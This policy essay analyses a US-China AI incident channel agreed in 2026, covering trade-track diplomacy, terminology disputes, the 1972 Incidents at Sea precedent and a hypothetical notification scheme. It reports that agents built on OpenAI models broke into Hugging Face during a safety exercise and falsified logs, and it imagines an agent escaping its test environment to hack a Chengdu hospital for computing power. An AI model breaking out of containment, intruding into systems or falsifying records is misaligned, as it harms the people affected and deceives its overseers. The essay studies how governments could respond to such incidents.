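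The danger became much less theoretical over the summer. VOA cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and falsified logs to try to hide what they had done. (An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks online by itself.) Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Because these agents were American, even Chinese officials who didn't believe in AGI had reason to worry about them.

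In September the two governments discussed AI in their eighth round of trade consultations. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the talks, according to the Wallstreetcn report *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026). China's commerce ministry called it the first AI dialogue under the trade mechanism, as reported in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). On 25 September, at the end of Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced the dialogue and the incident channel. China confirmed both the next day.

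The Americans had therefore dropped what Sullivan thought made Beijing suspicious. A channel for incidents doesn't restrict anyone's models, and China gives up nothing by having one. That has little to do with stability, and neither does the point Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution adds, that Trump's confidence in the American lead made it easier for him to approve the talks.

### What is the channel for?

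The channel is meant to stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche gives the example of AI agents getting into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. He writes that it is unclear how either government would assure the other that "a deliberate attack was not underway." Thomas Schelling had the same worry about nuclear forces, though a stray AI agent would usually do much less harm than a bomber.

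The wider dialogue has a looser agenda. Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that he expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, a commentary for the Chinese outlet Caixin, Abiri (2026) likewise proposes that the two sides next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

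Nobody has published rules for the channel. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it isn't clear which incidents are serious enough to warrant using it or what each side would tell the other. Stephen Wu, an investment fund manager quoted in The Straits Times, asks whether an "incident" could mean a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and who sits at each end of the line.

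Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at a Washington consultancy, told VOA that both governments would first need to make their own AI companies report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on which incidents to tell each other about, and probably assign technical staff to the job. Without domestic reporting rules, a government could have a good communication channel with its rival but no useful information to share.

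### Why trade officials?

Neither government has fully explained why the AI talks belong with trade officials. The simplest explanation is that the trade consultations were already working. Bessent and He met regularly and could speak for their presidents, while the official nuclear talks had been suspended for more than two years. Bessent had also made AI one of his main subjects and, Berkowitz reports, concentrated on the channel in the meetings before the summit.

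The arrangement has some advantages. Most AI incidents will probably affect companies, banks or hospitals, and few will involve missiles. A nuclear forum would also have brought in disputes about arsenals and Taiwan. But trade officials handle tariffs and chip rules, so Chinese negotiators can easily turn the talks to export controls, as they did in Geneva. They can also offer cooperation on incidents in return for chips, or withdraw it when they object to a new restriction.

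Trade officials are also the wrong contacts if an AI agent gets near a missile base. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the September agreements deal with military crisis communications separately. No published text specifies which channel to use when an incident starts in a civilian network and reaches a military one.

The next round was due on 27 November, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report. It also described several rounds of preparation over the agenda and participants, again under the trade mechanism. It isn't clear from public reports whether the meeting took place.

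The presidents' meeting in Shenzhen eight days earlier added little about the channel. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), says Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks but doesn't mention the channel. Trump announced joint guardrails but gave no details. According to The Straits Times, he and Xi will probably meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, which would give them another chance to settle who will answer when the other government uses the channel.

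### "Super intelligence" or "artificial intelligence"?

The two governments haven't agreed on what to call the technology either. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints their announcements of the dialogue and the channel together. The two texts match almost word for word, except that the American one uses "super intelligence (SI)" where the Chinese one uses "AI."

The White House said that both sides had agreed to use the new term. Trump wrote after the talks that Xi "seemed to like" it. According to Mint, China's foreign ministry neither confirmed nor denied this, replying that China "respects the US side's wording" and that everyone could seek consensus as the technology developed. A day before Trump told reporters that Xi liked his term, the Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting still used "artificial intelligence," according to KJZZ.

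Here Washington wanted Beijing to repeat a phrase, and Beijing politely declined. The reverse happened with "constructive strategic stability," when critics in Washington feared that the Americans had carelessly repeated a Chinese phrase and would later be held to its Chinese meaning.

The disagreement over the name is mostly harmless, because the White House uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. But the term could cause trouble if someone read it in the researchers' stricter sense. An AI agent that accidentally got into a hospital's systems would hardly qualify as superintelligent, so an official who wanted to avoid an embarrassing call could argue that no "SI incident" had occurred.

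The two governments use different names for AI, but both know roughly what they are talking about, and they wrote matching commitments about it. "Strategic stability" is harder because they use the same phrase for different things. A reader who compares the texts will notice the two names for AI at once, but could miss the disagreement about "strategic stability."

### Do shared terms have to come first?

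Liu Chong left the Shanghai nuclear session in 2024 wanting a shared framework for analysing deterrence. In September 2026 he similarly proposed that the two countries adopt common terms for AI risks and common levels of response.

A good practical argument for this is that the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security." In English, an AI safety incident suggests an accident, while a security incident suggests an intruder. A Chinese official could send a message about an AI *anquan* incident without specifying which kind it was, which is what the American recipient would most want to know.

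Glossaries can fix problems of this kind. In 2015 the five permanent members of the UN Security Council published a glossary of nuclear terms, and China led the work. Li Bin and Rose Gottemoeller, then the State Department's senior arms control official, both thought it was necessary, according to The Diplomat, though some people considered it a distraction. American and Chinese scholars had already produced their own nuclear glossary in 2008, and scholars from the two countries have since worked on one for AI.

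The 2015 glossary defines technical terms, such as those for monitoring tests and producing nuclear material. Li pointed out that it omits several general terms that matter more to the disagreement, including compellence, arms race and threat. The five governments probably left these out because agreeing on what counts as a threat, unlike agreeing on what enriched uranium is, would mean giving up part of their policies.

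Li's explanation of "threat" bears on AI incidents. In his account, Americans call someone a threat when they have both the ability and the intention to do harm, while Chinese officials speak of security challenges, which can include any potentially dangerous situation, whatever anyone intends. His example is an American nuclear warhead designed to penetrate underground bunkers. Americans considered it harmless to China because they meant it for North Korea, but China considered it a problem because it made nuclear use easier. If Li is right, an American message that an intrusion was an accident will reassure Beijing less than Washington expects, because it explains the intention without making the capability any less alarming.

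According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues think a broad agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers share an understanding of "AI stability" and of why restraint would benefit them all. Their precedent is the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which they say became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons.

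That history doesn't quite support the conclusion. According to James Acton, Soviet leaders never accepted mutual vulnerability as a goal. The superpowers were both vulnerable and had a common interest, but they didn't share a theory. The example shows that countries need overlapping interests to limit a technology. A lack of overlap is still a serious obstacle for AI, and a shared definition of stability wouldn't remove it, because one country is ahead, wants to stay ahead, and is restricting the other's access to chips.

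The argument is also about restraint, meaning an agreement not to build or spread something. The incident channel requires much less of the two governments, because either can report an accident while believing that its rival's whole AI policy is destabilizing.

### What two navies agreed in 1972

The United States and the Soviet Union had an agreement of this more modest kind. During the 1960s their warships shadowed and harassed each other, and in May 1967 an American destroyer collided with Soviet warships on two consecutive days. In the Incidents at Sea agreement of May 1972, the two governments promised to keep their ships clear of each other's formations, to use agreed signals, not to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at passing ships, and to warn of exercises that might endanger shipping. Their naval officers met every year to go over what had gone wrong.

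The agreement didn't limit the size of either navy or settle why the ships were there. It even left one of its main rules vague. Soviet negotiators wanted a fixed minimum distance between ships, but the Americans resisted, and the agreement left the distance to the captains' judgement. The navies remained rivals and kept following each other, but they had fewer dangerous encounters.

This is a good precedent for the AI channel, but there are some differences:

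- A warship flies a flag, so a captain knows whose it is. An AI agent may run on servers in a third country.
- Naval officers take orders from their governments. Private companies run most AI agents, and the government may be the last to hear about an accident.
- A captain can see a gun pointing at his ship. An intrusion may go unnoticed for weeks, and its purpose may never be clear.
- The 1972 negotiators and the people who later reviewed incidents were largely sailors, who understood each other's work. The AI channel has so far belonged to trade officials.

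The first and third of these make definitions more important for AI than they were at sea. The 1972 agreement could define a warship partly by the outward marks of its nationality, which a captain could see, but an AI "incident" has no such marks. So Liu has a point about terms, although he needs narrower terms than "strategic stability".

China's record with such arrangements is mixed. In 2014 it agreed on rules with the United States for encounters at sea and in the air, without accepting the American view of who may sail where. But it cancelled regular talks on maritime safety in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, so the line between them did not help in that crisis.

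### An AI agent in a hospital

Suppose that an American laboratory is testing an agent, and the agent gets out of its test environment. Looking for more computing power, it breaks into the network of a hospital in Chengdu and disables the system that schedules operations. The hospital's technicians can see that the traffic comes from American servers, but they can't see why. (Chan told VOA that an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital is the sort of case the two sides would probably focus on.)

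Neither government can use the channel until Washington knows that the agent is American, and the laboratory might take some time to find out. In the Hugging Face case, the attack ran from 11 to 13 July 2026, but OpenAI discovered only on 20 July, according to its technical report, that its agents had probably been responsible. With a similar delay, the hospital would spend a week dealing with an unexplained American intrusion. The two governments would therefore need a rule for questions as well as notices. Beijing should be able to ask "Is this yours?" and get an answer by a deadline, even if the first answer is that Washington does not know yet.

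They would also have to decide what makes an agent American. That is easy here because the developer, the operator and the servers are all in the United States. It is harder if a criminal in a third country downloads a Chinese model and uses it to attack a hospital in Ohio. Bessent would call this a Chinese attack because the model is Chinese, but the developer has no record of how the criminal used it, and Beijing may learn of the attack from the news. If a Chinese company runs its own agent on chips it rents in Malaysia, the Malaysian data centre may have the best records. A workable rule might make whichever government can order the agent shut down responsible for notification, though in the Ohio case that may be neither Washington nor Beijing.

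The next question is how serious the damage must be. The experts VOA interviewed would draw the line in different places. Triolo expects that an agent gaining unauthorised access to a website could be enough, while Chan has in mind serious physical or economic harm. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, says that leaders should hear quickly about anything affecting nuclear command and control. Levels of response could accommodate all three, as in this invented scheme:

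| What the agent has done | Who calls whom | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| Entered a hospital's website and done no damage | Technical staff | Within a week |
| Copied or changed patients' records | Technical staff and a named official | Within a day |
| Shut down the hospital | Senior officials | Within two hours |
| Reached a military or nuclear network | The leaders' offices | Immediately |

Choosing a row in the table requires knowing what the agent did, and the victim usually learns that first. An American laboratory might believe an incident belonged in the first row when its effects on patients in Chengdu already put it in the third. So the two governments would have to let either side raise the level.

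They would then need to agree on what goes into the message. A useful one would explain how the agent got in, which systems it touched and how to remove it. But this would tell Beijing what the American model can do and reveal a software flaw that American hospitals may not have repaired yet. In return, Chinese technicians would have to describe the damage, which would show how well they monitor their networks. According to Hatz, Ding studied American cooperation with Russia and China on nuclear safety and found that sharing more complex technologies takes close technical cooperation and a lot of trust, because each side risks exposing sensitive information. Triolo thinks the channel's survival depends on how the two sides protect what they share.

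Chinese officials might not believe even a complete message. Suppose they review 100 past intrusions like this one and find that 70 were accidents and 30 were deliberate attacks. Washington sent honest notices after 56 of the accidents (80 percent) and false ones, as cover, after six of the attacks (20 percent). Six of the 62 notices were therefore false, so an official who receives a notice can lower the estimated chance that the intrusion was an attack from 30 percent to about 10 percent.

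If no notice arrives, an attack looks more likely than it would if the channel didn't exist. Washington failed to report 14 of the accidents and 24 of the attacks, so the chance of an attack rises from 30 to 63 percent. Yet Washington may be silent because the laboratory hasn't noticed, which is another reason to have reporting rules at home before opening the line. If attackers sent false notices as often as honest people sent real ones, the chance of an attack would stay at 30 percent after a notice.

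Washington therefore has to include something that an attacker would not want to share, such as working instructions for removing the agent, or access for Chinese technicians to the laboratory's records. The records might not be conclusive, since the agents in the Hugging Face case tried to falsify logs. Removing the agent would at least help the hospital, whatever Beijing thinks about American intentions.

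Most of these questions can be answered without a definition of strategic stability. An American official who holds the narrow view and a Chinese official who holds the broad one both want the hospital working again, and they could agree on a deadline and a telephone number. But the Chinese armed forces also run hospitals. If the agent had entered one of those, the American might think of it as a hospital, while a Chinese officer might see an intrusion into a military network. Both should then put the case in the bottom row of the table, and the officer doesn't need a broad view of stability to do so.

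The definitions would matter most if the accident happened during a political dispute. Suppose Trump had signed the delayed arms package for Taiwan the week before, and Beijing had suspended the AI dialogue in protest, as it suspended the nuclear talks in 2024. On the narrow view, this is when the two governments most need to talk, because officials who already expect the worst are more likely to mistake an accident for an attack. On the broad view, the United States has broken the political understanding behind the dialogue, and answering its calls as usual would make the breach seem unimportant.

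The two governments could agree in advance to keep the incident channel open even if either of them suspends the dialogue. They would not need a common definition to do this, and neither would have to give up any chips or models. But Beijing would have to accept that some contacts should continue whatever Washington does about Taiwan, and it has so far been reluctant to accept this for military contacts.
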